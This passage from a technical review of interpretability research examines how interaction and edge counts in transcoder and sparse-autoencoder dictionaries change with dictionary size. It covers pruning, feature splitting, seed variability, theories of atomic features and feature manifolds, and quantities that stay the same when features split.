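| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | One transcoder per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
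| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Dictionary size can't explain these differences, because the number of features is the same. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders also improved the graph scores more than any other method change Ameisen and colleagues tried. Comparing a small per-layer dictionary with a large cross-layer one would mix the effects of dictionary size and transcoder type, and might show the larger dictionary giving a smaller graph.

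The shorter graph may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, a set of Copenhagen features activates a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph lacks this chain. If the model does go through these steps, the cross-layer transcoder has reduced the interaction count by leaving them out.

### Pruning can change the count by itself

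Unpruned graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers usually count the nodes and edges that remain after pruning. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their total influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. If A is the table of rescaled edges, A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ of all three-step paths, and so on. With I as the identity matrix, the total is:

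A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they reach a chosen share of the total. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", a higher threshold keeps more nodes and raises the completeness score:

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
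| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

The last step adds 99 nodes but raises completeness by only 0.04, which suggests a long tail of nodes with little influence each.

Using the same threshold for every dictionary doesn't make the counts fully comparable, because a larger dictionary also leaves less influence to the error nodes. Suppose a small dictionary gives a graph with 5 error nodes that carry 8% of the influence each and 20 features that carry 3% each. Reaching 80% takes all 5 error nodes and 14 features. A larger dictionary might halve the error nodes' influence to 4% each and add 20 novel features that carry 1% each. Reaching 80% then takes the 5 error nodes and all 20 original features. The pruned graph grows from 14 features to 20, although no feature has split and none of the novel features is included.

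### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

The "during" test gives more direct evidence of splitting. Ameisen and colleagues ran it after noticing that their graphs contained many features that each seemed to make the model say the same word. No feature was active on all twelve prompts, and features seemed less general in larger transcoders. The researchers suggest that each feature may represent a different kind of context in which "during" comes next.

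The effect of feature splitting on an edge count depends on whether the count covers one prompt or many. Suppose that "say during" has split into four features, each active on a different three of the twelve prompts and each with ten incoming edges. The graph for any one prompt still has one such feature with ten edges into it, as it would before the split, so the average count per prompt doesn't change. If the earlier features are the same on every prompt, pooling the twelve graphs gives 40 distinct edges instead of 10.

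This splitting also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, since different features may play the same role in each. Ameisen and colleagues handle this by grouping related features into supernodes by hand. They note that a smaller transcoder might have more general features but would capture less of the model's computation. The test covers one word in one model, so it indicates the direction of change but not its rate.

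### Large connections that do nothing useful

Counting connections doesn't require choosing prompts, but the count includes interference weights. Olah and colleagues define these by their effect on the model's loss, regardless of their size. A connection is useful if removing it alone raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it about the same.

For example, suppose a connection from "mathematics" adds 1 to the model's score for "theorem" as the next word, and the model gives "theorem" a probability of 0.2 whenever "mathematics" is active. When the next word is "theorem", removing the connection raises the loss by 0.86. When it is another word, removing the connection lowers the loss by 0.14. The connection is useful only if "theorem" follows in more than about 14% of those cases. A connection of the same size to a word that never follows would be interference.

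Testing every connection in this way is impractical for a large dictionary, because the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. For 10 million features it would take about 47 trillion tests. Checking whether the two features are ever active together takes less computation. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive connections were unused. Often fewer than one in ten of the smallest connections were in use. Large negative connections were also frequently unused, but this is weaker evidence of interference, because a strong negative connection may be the reason its target is never active.

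Their cut-off keeps the largest one in a million connections, which would still leave about 47 million in a dictionary of 10 million features. It would also be useless for comparing dictionary sizes. A percentile cut-off keeps a fixed share of all connections, so the count must grow with the square of dictionary size whatever the network is like.

A fixed threshold on the size of a connection has a similar problem. Suppose that 10,000 source features and 10,000 target features are random unit vectors in 400 dimensions. About 5,500 of their 100 million inner products will exceed 0.2 in absolute value by chance. Doubling the number of features on each side quadruples this count to about 22,000. The growth exponent is therefore 2, the same as under full inheritance, even though no features have split and all the connections are due to chance. Real features don't have random directions, so this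 calculation is only a baseline, but it shows that an exponent close to 2 is not in itself evidence that child features inherit their parents' connections.

### Counting useful connections instead

Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out interference by weighting each connection by how active the two features are together. If V is the connection from feature s to feature t, the weighted value is:

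V × (average of aₛ × aₜ) / (average of aₜ)

For a feature that makes the model say the name of a game, many of the largest raw connections came from features with no clear relation to games. After weighting, many more of the top connections made sense. But weighting also ranks some tiny connections highly because the features they link are often active together, and it handles inhibition poorly.

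If interactions are counted by applying a threshold to this weighted value, splitting the source could also affect the count differently from splitting the target. Suppose the source splits into four alternatives, each active on a quarter of the original tokens and with the same connection to the target. The average of aₛ × aₜ, and therefore the weighted value, falls to a quarter for each child. All four could then fall below a threshold that the parent passed, reducing the count from one to zero. If the target splits in this way instead, both averages fall to a quarter, so each child keeps the parent's full value and the count could rise from one to four.

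*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured the usefulness of weights directly, which was feasible because the model has only one layer. The researchers removed individual weights from the expanded model and calculated the average change in loss over a billion tokens. They found useful and harmful weights at every magnitude. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to parts of Chinese characters and were useful. For a feature active at the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights pointed to tokens in Arabic script and were harmful or had little effect.

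Ranking weights by their effect on the model's output worked better than ranking them by size. In each family of weights, the useful weight with the largest effect had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. But weights with moderate effects still included both useful and harmful ones, so this ranking also provides no clean cut-off.

The study also estimated how many useful weights there are from a random sample of 7,765. Applying its percentages to all 331 million weights gives a wide range of counts:

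| Weights counted | Share of all weights | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight that lowers the loss on average | 47.6% | 158 million |
| The most useful, up to 99% of the total benefit | 13.6% | 45 million |
| The most useful, up to 90% of the total benefit | 2.43% | 8 million |

The benefit here is the sum of the useful weights' separate effects, and removing many weights together could have a different effect. Even the smallest of these numbers exceeds the original model's 2.9 million parameters. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would give fewer useful connections, so they don't treat the count as a property of the network. The study used a single transcoder, so it can't show whether the share of useful connections changes with dictionary size.

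If the number of connections above a magnitude threshold rises with dictionary size, the additional connections could be useful, harmful or ones that never operate.

### Active pairs in dictionaries of 32,000 and 131,000 features

The number of features active on a token limits how many edges that token can have. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports the average number of active features for public transcoders, including two for Llama 3.1 8B that differ fourfold in size and two for Gemma 3 4B that have the same size but different sparsity settings. The last column of the table gives the number of feature pairs possible at that average.

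| Transcoder | Features in the layer | Active per token | Active pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, smaller | 32,768 | 52 | 1,326 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, larger | 131,072 | 53 | 1,378 |
| Gemma 3 4B, sparser | 262,144 | 47 | 1,081 |
| Gemma 3 4B, less sparse | 262,144 | 154 | 11,781 |

The larger Llama transcoder has 16 times as many total pairs as the smaller one, but only 4% more active pairs. For Gemma, changing the sparsity setting at a fixed dictionary size multiplies the number of active pairs by 11. In these examples, the number of active pairs per token depends far more on the sparsity setting than on dictionary size.

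The count for Llama is flat mostly because both transcoders use a TopK rule, which keeps a set number of the highest-scoring features and turns off the rest. When features split into children that would be active together, L0 can't rise, so the children have to displace other features. A constant number of active pairs in TopK dictionaries is therefore not evidence that siblings are alternatives.

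### Several features for one neuron

The number of neurons doesn't depend on dictionary size, so neurons can serve as a fixed reference for comparing dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for transcoder features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match the same neuron. The researchers trained transcoders of five sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each with 64 active features per token. The share of neurons with at least one matching feature rose from 78% with about 32,000 features to 93% with about 256,000, and was still 93% with a million.

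In a public transcoder with 262,144 features for this model, matched neurons had a median of two features each and a mean of 2.5. Fully representing one neuron takes two features at any dictionary size, one for each sign, because this model's neurons can have positive or negative activations while a transcoder feature can only be positive or zero. Only the occasional copies beyond these two could reflect splitting.

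This affects any comparison between neurons and features. If two connected neurons each become two features, one connection between neurons can become as many as four between features. The increase comes from the different sign conventions, and enlarging the dictionary further wouldn't cause it again.

According to the paper, feature splitting doesn't appear in its transcoders by default. Bushnaq and colleagues found splitting in transcoders for a different, much smaller model, so whether splitting appears may depend on the model or the training method. The "during" test also involved transcoders with far more features.

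The share of nodes of a particular kind may be easier to compare across graphs of different sizes than the number of nodes. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, features that match neurons made up between 56% and 61% of the nodes in attribution graphs, whether pruning left 10 features per token or 100.

### Pass rates that fall without any splitting

The weight-based study by Liu and Deng found fewer attention specialists in a larger dictionary, but that dictionary was for a different model. Key hubs follow the same pattern. A feature is a key hub if, in at least one attention head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. Key hubs make up 6.15% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 0.85% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionaries are twice as large.

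Splitting could contribute to the gap, but so could dictionary size by itself. Liu and Deng spread each feature's attention over the whole dictionary, not just over the few features that would be active on a real token. If a query feature has ten favoured targets with equal scores, and all its other targets score lower by the same amount, that difference must be at least 10.3 in a dictionary of 16,384 features, and 11.0 in one of 32,768, for the ten to receive 95% of its attention. A feature with a difference of 10.5 would count as a specialist in the smaller dictionary but not in the larger one, even if its scores were the same in both.

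The pass rate for query specialists also varies between models of the same family, from 39.54% in Gemma-2-2B to 53.82% in Gemma-2-9B. Differences between the Gemma and Llama models could therefore account for part of the gap.

### Cut-offs and random seeds

An attribution graph includes only features that were active on the prompt. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined how much depends on the cut-off between active and inactive features in TopK dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary keeps the two highest-scoring features, and the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If a change in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The third feature's activation jumps from 0 to 2.9, although its score hasn't changed.

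Li set one active feature to zero and recorded which features the next layer's dictionary selected, using five public pairs of dictionaries for small open Pythia models. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change, measured as the sum of squared changes in activation. In a pair of dictionaries without a TopK rule, where activations rise smoothly from zero, the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, so the large jumps come mostly from the TopK rule.

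A standard attribution graph has no edges to inactive features, so it can't predict which of them an intervention will activate. Li proposes a "margin graph", which predicts how the score of every feature will change and then applies the TopK rule again. On one pair of dictionaries, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But the margin graph did worse than the standard one when Li used the predicted activations to estimate the intervention's effect on subject-verb agreement. The features that became active or inactive implied a larger change than the model made.

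This result complicates counting edges, because including features just below the cut-off gives a better account of the dictionary but, in this test, a worse account of the model's behaviour. The public TopK dictionaries all have 32,768 features, so the study doesn't show whether the cut-off matters more in larger ones. It might, because the siblings of an active feature could have scores close to its own.

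The cut-off also affects comparisons between random seeds. Dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features, even with the same size and settings. When Li translated a graph from one seed's features into another's, much of the graph disappeared if only the selected features from each seed were kept. The missing part belonged to features just below the cut-off. Two seeds' graphs can therefore seem to show different interactions when they differ only in which of several close candidates were selected.

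Disagreement between seeds may also increase with size. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that, in the transcoders of five sizes for Gemma 3 4B, features with a close match in another seed accounted for 30% of activations in the smallest dictionary and 14% in the largest. An edge has a counterpart in another seed only if the features at both ends do. If the two ends were independent, both would have a match for about 9% of edges in the smallest dictionary and 2% in the largest. The total number of edges could still be similar across seeds, so a study of dictionary size should compare totals before matching individual edges.

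### What a controlled comparison would need

None of these comparisons changes dictionary size while holding L0, reconstruction error and pruning fixed. Doing so is not usually possible, because at the same L0 a larger dictionary normally has a lower reconstruction error, as it did in the 18-layer model. Raising the sparsity penalty until the errors match would lower L0, so when the penalty is the main adjustable setting, researchers can match either L0 or error at each size, but not both.

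A practical alternative is to train dictionaries at every combination of several sizes and several penalties. Researchers could then estimate one growth exponent from dictionaries with the same L0 and another from dictionaries with the same error. If the two exponents were similar, the result wouldn't depend much on which quantity was matched, but if they differed, reporting only one would be misleading.

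The grid would need several other controls:

- Every dictionary should describe the same layers of the same network, use the same architecture and see the same training text. Each should also train until its results stop changing, so that a large dictionary isn't simply less finished than a small one.
- The size on the horizontal axis should be the number of features that are ever active. In one set of transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the nominal size doubled from 524,288 features to about a million, but the number in use stayed at about 262,000.
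- At least three sizes are necessary to tell different patterns of inheritance apart, with at least two seeds at each size to show how much the count varies by chance.
- The study should use the same prompts throughout and report both the average count per prompt and the number of distinct edges over all prompts. The "during" test suggests that these could grow at very different rates.
- Counts should appear for several thresholds, including a fixed edge strength and a fixed share of influence. The influence of error nodes needs separate treatment, for example by requiring the kept features to carry the same share of the total influence at every size.
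- Researchers should intervene on a sample of edges in the original network at each size. Otherwise, a rise in the count could come from edges that the network doesn't have.

Researchers could also test the counting rules on a case with a known answer by splitting some of a trained dictionary's features by hand. For example, they could replace one feature with two copies that are active on different kinds of text. The reconstruction would stay exactly the same, so any change in the count would come from the split. Repeating the test with copies that are active together would show how each rule responds to both kinds of split before anyone applies it to dictionaries that differ in many ways at once.

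The amount of computation seems manageable for a small model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on a billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. A grid of three sizes (125,000, 500,000 and 2 million features), three penalties and three seeds would have 27 transcoders. If training time is proportional to the number of features, training them all would take about 2,500 hours on one chip, or a little over three days on 32. Computing the graphs and checking edges in the original network would take more time.

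## Does the number of features level off as dictionaries grow?

Whether interaction counts eventually stop growing depends on whether the network has a fixed number of features. If it has a million, for example, then once a dictionary contains them all, making it larger should leave the number of features in use at a million and the number of pairs at about 500 billion. If a larger dictionary can always divide features further, both counts can keep growing.

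Researchers disagree about which of these is right, partly because they disagree about whether a network has true features. The table lists four views and what each implies for interaction counts.

| View | What larger dictionaries do | Interaction counts in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| The most finely split features are the true ones | Separate features that smaller dictionaries merged | Rise until splitting ends, then stay at their highest level |
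| The network has a finite set of atomic features, and many split features are combinations of them | Eventually replace the combinations with atomic features | May rise and fall on the way, then level off |
| No set of features is privileged | Describe the same activity in different ways | Have no natural limit, and differ from one dictionary to another |
| Some features are continuous families | Divide each family into smaller and smaller pieces | Connections can rise without end, though edges on one token need not |

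Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about dictionaries of unlimited size is a version of the view that the most finely split features are the true ones. More than one view could be right about the same network, which might, for example, have atomic features for people and places but a continuous family for dates.

### A theory with a finite set of features

Peng and colleagues give a precise version of the atomic view. They assume that a network has a fixed set of M features, and that every activation vector is a sum of at most K of them, each in a positive amount. They also assume that the features' directions differ enough that these amounts can be recovered from the vector. M can be much larger than the number of dimensions as long as K is small. For example, a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon might activate features for tennis, each player, England and a decisive win,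 while nearly all the others stay inactive.

From this assumption, they prove that the atomic set is the only efficient dictionary. No other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K of them to describe some vectors exactly. Any dictionary that does so for every vector with exactly M features, using at most K at a time, must be the atomic one.

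The proof requires every combination of K features to occur on some possible input, in sufficiently varied amounts. This is demanding because some features, such as those for a comma and a question mark, can't both be active on one token. The theorem also doesn't cover dictionaries with more than M features that use K or more at a time, which are the ones that matter for whether the count levels off. The features beyond M would have nothing new to represent, but training that rewards sparsity could still lead them to represent combinations, as in Dorrell's argument.

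Real dictionaries probably have far fewer than M features. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, which implies that even an undersized dictionary finds the most common atomic features. They give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and can keep only a small vocabulary. The word "sidewalktree" would shorten many descriptions. But to describe a tree on its own, this person would also need a word meaning "without the sidewalk", and those two words would be no better than "tree" and "sidewalk".

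More exactly, a dictionary of n features recovers an atomic feature if the feature is common enough compared with everything that doesn't fit:

frequency of the feature ≥ C × (total frequency of all atomic features after the n most common)

The constant C doesn't depend on n. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of dictionary size, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion in simulations than this guarantees. The result assumes that the limit on active features equals K, which is unknown for real networks. It also assumes that any two features sometimes occur separately.

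A separate theorem covers parent features that are active whenever their children are. Here a large enough dictionary recovers when each feature is active, but not necessarily its direction. Let "mathematics" have direction m and activation x, and let "algebra" have direction u and activation y. For any λ of zero or more:

xm + yu = (x + λy)m + y(u − λm)

Both sides use two features that are active on the same inputs, but the features' connections can differ. Suppose the encoder direction of "say theorem" has an inner product of 0.7 with m and zero with u. Then "algebra" has no connection to "say theorem" when λ is 0, but a connection of −0.35 when λ is 0.5, before any rescaling of the "algebra" direction to length 1. The larger activation of "mathematics" offsets this negative connection, so the total contribution stays the same. Two dictionaries could therefore find the same atomic features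 and still have different numbers of connections.

### Features that persist as dictionaries grow

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on about 90 million texts for two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They repeatedly doubled the dictionary size, from 512 features to 131,072. If the theory is right, many features of a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. The table gives the number and share of features that had a match in every larger dictionary, using one-to-one matches with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

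| Dictionary size | Persistent features, Gemini | Persistent features, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 (59%) | 259 (51%) |
| 4,096 | 2,974 (73%) | 2,841 (69%) |
| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) |

Most features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries persisted in larger ones. More common features were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. The larger dictionaries had a similar number of broad features and many more narrow ones. In ordinary clustering, by contrast, all the groups tend to shrink as their number increases.

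However, the number of persistent features shows no sign of levelling off. For Gemini, it rose more than fivefold as the dictionary grew eightfold, from 4,096 to 32,768 features. The comparison somewhat favours the larger dictionary because it had to match only two others, while the smaller one had to match five. Even so, the results are better evidence that many features are stable than that their number is finite. If there is a finite set, these dictionaries may be far too small to show its size.

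The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different text will share features. Between dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

The third prediction is that large dictionaries will contain parent features alongside their children. The return of the "begins with a" feature is one example, and Peng and colleagues saw the same decline and recovery for other letters. In the largest Gemini dictionary, they found 114,762 pairs in which a broad feature was usually active whenever a narrower one was. One chain of such pairs runs from food to potatoes to hash browns.

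The directions of the features that best detected prefixes beginning with "a" also became less similar, with their median cosine similarity falling from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072. We would expect this if child features stop including a copy of their parent's direction, and with it the parent's connections.

These results have three main limits. First, the tests used embeddings of whole texts, while attribution graphs describe features on individual tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

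Second, the numbers depend on the matching rule. When features were matched by an activation correlation of at least 0.7 instead of by decoder similarity, the persistent share at 4,096 features was 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. Between the two models' largest dictionaries, about 11,000 features matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7 and about 27,000 at 0.5.

Third, the larger dictionaries also had a higher limit on active features. When Peng and colleagues gave the 4,096-feature dictionaries the same limit as the largest ones, persistence fell from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. The extent of persistence therefore depends on the limit, but changing the limit doesn't account for all of it.

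### The case against a privileged set

Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size gives a unique, complete and indivisible set of features. Some of their evidence also fits the atomic theory, which predicts that small dictionaries will be incomplete. The main disagreement is over combinations such as "blue square". Leask and colleagues expect these especially in larger dictionaries, whereas Peng and colleagues expect them to split into separate features once a dictionary has enough features and can use enough of them at once.

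The GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues don't show whether the number of features levels off as dictionaries grow. They all had the same sparsity penalty, and L0, the average number of active features per token, stayed between 42 and 44 as dictionary size rose from 3,072 to 98,304 features. If the network uses many more atomic features than that on a typical token, dictionaries of every size tested could still contain features that combine several atomic ones. Leask and colleagues also note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. A better test would be to train larger dictionaries with more active features per token and check whether the "Albert Einstein" feature still decomposes.

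Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness more directly. They trained dictionaries on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

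Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP in Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072 features in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In Pythia, the shared fraction fell as the dictionaries grew, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that dictionaries seem to diverge with scale.

Peng and colleagues found a similar decline in their Gemini dictionaries, from 92% at 512 features to 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. But the number of persistent features barely changed with the seed. At 4,096 features, it was 2,974 for one seed and 2,979 for another.

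A falling overlap is compatible with a finite set. Suppose a network has a million features, and every dictionary finds the 10,000 most common ones and fills its remaining places with a random selection of the others. Two seeds would then share the following proportions on average:

| Dictionary size | Shared features |
|---|---|
| 12,500 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 500,000 | 51% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

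Agreement between dictionaries falls as they add rare features and recovers only when they contain a large part of the set. The experiments so far could all have used dictionaries too small for agreement to recover. In Pythia, the most frequently active features tended to appear in every dictionary and the rarest in only one, although there were many exceptions.

Nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds give a rough idea of how large the set would have to be. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. That is about 11,500 unmatched features per dictionary and 103,000 across all nine, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. Many could be genuine features that the other dictionaries missed, since some had clear interpretations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

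The unmatched features could also be different ways of dividing the same activity, which is closer to Paulo and Belrose's view. The unmatched share fell as they added seeds, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero. If dictionaries selected features at random from a finite set, every feature should eventually turn up again, so this result is some evidence against that simple picture, though it relies on extrapolating from nine dictionaries.

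Agreement across seeds was lower for dictionaries trained with a TopK rule than for those trained with a penalty on total activation, even at similar sparsity. Longer training increased agreement, which suggests that some of the differences between seeds come from unfinished training.

### A small network where the count levels off

Judging whether a feature count should level off is easier when the task limits how many meaningful features there can be. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* used small networks trained on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. The dictionaries ranged from 32 to 1,024 features, or from half to 16 times the size of the 64-neuron hidden layer.

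The study measured what it calls the effective number of features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, then:

H = −(the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ over all features)

F = eᴴ

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one splits into two alternatives, each with half its share, F rises to 4.76. Splitting therefore increases F, and nothing in the formula forces F to level off.

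As dictionaries grew, the number of features, F, levelled off with a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more but kept rising with a penalty of 0.01. In the study's interpretation, the continued rise reflects arbitrary subdivision, much as a coastline's measured length increases with shorter rulers. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

The result shows that a larger dictionary doesn't have to yield a larger feature count. But this is harder to apply to a language model, where nobody knows the correct count in advance. If researchers choose the penalty because it makes the count level off, the levelling off is no longer evidence that the set of features is finite. The study recommends comparing networks measured with the same settings rather than relying on the absolute numbers.

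The interaction count can also grow while F stays stable, because rarely active features add little to F but still form pairs. Suppose a dictionary has 100 equally active features, and a larger one adds 1,000 rare features that together account for 1% of the activation. F rises only from 100 to 108, but the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 to 604,450.

### Counting features that pass an outside check

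One way to exclude meaningless features is to count only those that match an independent record. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, did this for embeddings that each summarise a year of satellite observations of a 10-metre square of land. They looked for features that respond to wildfire. The average activation of such a feature should differ between burned and unburned land in the year after a fire, but not in earlier years, and the difference should later fade.

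Even with this check, the answer depends on how large a difference must be to count. Young and Keshav compared dictionaries from 4 to 64 times the size of the embedding. Over this range, the typical feature's difference fell about 50-fold, so the same threshold was about 14 times the typical difference in the smallest dictionary but 660 times in the largest.

With the fixed threshold, the number of verified features did not grow in three of the four settings tested and grew 1.6-fold in the fourth. With a threshold of 29 times each dictionary's typical difference, the number grew in all four.

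Both the fixed and the scaled threshold can distort the feature count. As with edges, a split can push all of a burn feature's children below a fixed threshold, even though the embedding still contains information about the fire. The scaled threshold is about 50 times lower in the largest dictionary than in the smallest, so it can admit features that would have been too weak to count in the smallest.

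The number of verified features is also a poor guide to how much information they carry together. For wildfires in the western United States, Young and Keshav raised the scaled threshold from a quarter to four times its usual value. The number of burn features fell from 74 to 4, but the share of 207 other fires assigned to the right year using those features together fell only from 88% to 84%.

The group was also more stable across five random seeds than its individual features. It had between 25 and 38 features, and its average direction was nearly the same from seed to seed, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.96. The median similarity between a feature and its best match in another seed was only 0.63.

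### Features that can be divided without end

Some quantities, such as dates, sizes and angles, may have no smallest natural unit. Dividing a quantity into finer features can increase the number of interactions. Suppose a network adds two numbers, and a dictionary has one feature for each possible last digit of each number. The last digit of the answer depends on both digits, so 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of features have a joint effect. A larger dictionary might have a feature for each two-digit ending of each number, from 00 to 99, which gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs for the last two digits of the answer.

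Both tables describe the same rule, which is addition that drops any carry beyond the last column. Ten times as many features give 100 times as many pairs, so the growth exponent is 2. If the numbers can have decimal places, the table can grow without limit. Each sum still has only one active pair if each number activates one feature.

There is also a description that doesn't grow. Place the numbers at equal intervals around a circle, so that adding them means adding their angles, A and B. The coordinates of the answer are then:

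cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

There are four products, whether the circle has 10 positions or 100. Dictionary features can't be negative, so each coordinate needs one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values. Each number then has four features, so there are at most 16 pairs. The 10,000 pairs in the larger table therefore come from dividing the circle into separate features, not from the rule itself.

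### When features pile up on a common family

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how a dictionary would handle such families. A feature manifold is a set of values that vary continuously in one or more dimensions, such as the points on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a circle, the dictionaries covered it with features that were each active on a short arc. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. A dictionary may therefore keep dividing common manifolds into smaller pieces when it could be representing rarer features.

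The model ranks the features of the network from the most common to the rarest and has two exponents:

frequency of the feature at rank i ∝ i^−(1 + α)

loss on a feature with n dictionary features assigned to it ∝ n^−β

When α is larger, features become rare more quickly down the list. A larger β makes the loss fall faster as a manifold gets more pieces, so adding another soon helps little.

If β is greater than α, the number of network features that the dictionary represents grows in proportion to dictionary size. If β is less than α, the number grows more slowly, in proportion to dictionary size raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α), and a growing share of the dictionary goes to dividing common manifolds. For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the power is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times larger represents only about 25 times as many network features.

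A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a network whose most common feature was a manifold and whose other features were indivisible. With β far below α, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million features of the network. The other 97 million or so were pieces of the manifold, so about 94% of all pairs in the dictionary would consist of two pieces of that manifold.

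Nobody has measured either exponent reliably, so it is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, feature frequency fell with rank as a power law with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues suggest that α might therefore be about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, and any positive β would prevent a pile-up. The frequencies of dictionary features may also differ from those of the network's own features, particularly if splitting is common. A more speculative estimate of α, based on how language models improve with size, is about 0.07 to 0.34.

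The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic because features in real networks vary in strength. It is probably the best argument against a pile-up. A circle whose points vary in this way would need only four features, as in the short description of addition.

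If a dictionary divides a manifold finely, neighbouring features should point in nearly the same direction. Few features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries have such close neighbours. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these features in a dictionary of about 262,000 features and found that their neighbours never activated in a sample of more than 250 million tokens of text. Close neighbours were more common in a dictionary for Inception-v1, an image classifier, but some of those may be duplicates of the same feature.

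## Which quantities stay the same when features split?

Nobody knows whether the number of features in a language model levels off, so interaction counts from larger and larger dictionaries may never settle on one value. We can instead look for quantities that stay the same when features split. Some measures do change, such as SAR₁, which rose from 0 to 1/3 when one feature split into two halves.

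Testing a candidate requires an ideal split, one that changes the description of the network's activity but not the activity itself. There are two simple kinds. In a copying split, every child has the same connections as its parent. In a sharing split, the children's contributions add up to the parent's on every token:

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … = ad

Children that are active one at a time satisfy this equation if the active child makes the same contribution as the parent did. A split can also be of both kinds, for example when two features each have the parent's direction and half its activation. Two copies that are both fully active do not satisfy the equation, because together they contribute twice as much as the parent did.

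### Adding up contributions

The simplest candidate is the total contribution of a family of features to one target. An edge is an activation times a connection, so for two children and a target with encoder direction eₜ:

a₁(d₁ · eₜ) + a₂(d₂ · eₜ) = (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂) · eₜ = a(d · eₜ)

The children's edges therefore add up to the parent's edge under any sharing split. The "mathematics" feature's edge of 2.8 into "say theorem" could divide in several ways:

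| Edges from the children | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.8, with the other child inactive | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3.8 and −1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Only the signed sum stays the same when a feature splits. The sum of absolute values increases when the children have opposite signs, which will matter for attribution graph scores. The signed sum also stays the same for paths through attention heads, as long as the attention patterns stay fixed. In a cross-layer transcoder, the signed sum is preserved if the children match the parent at every layer the parent writes to before the target.

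In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the total of all edges into a feature, including those from prompt tokens and error nodes, doesn't depend on the source dictionary. The edges add up to the feature's input before the threshold, which is computed from the network's own activations and the feature's encoder direction.

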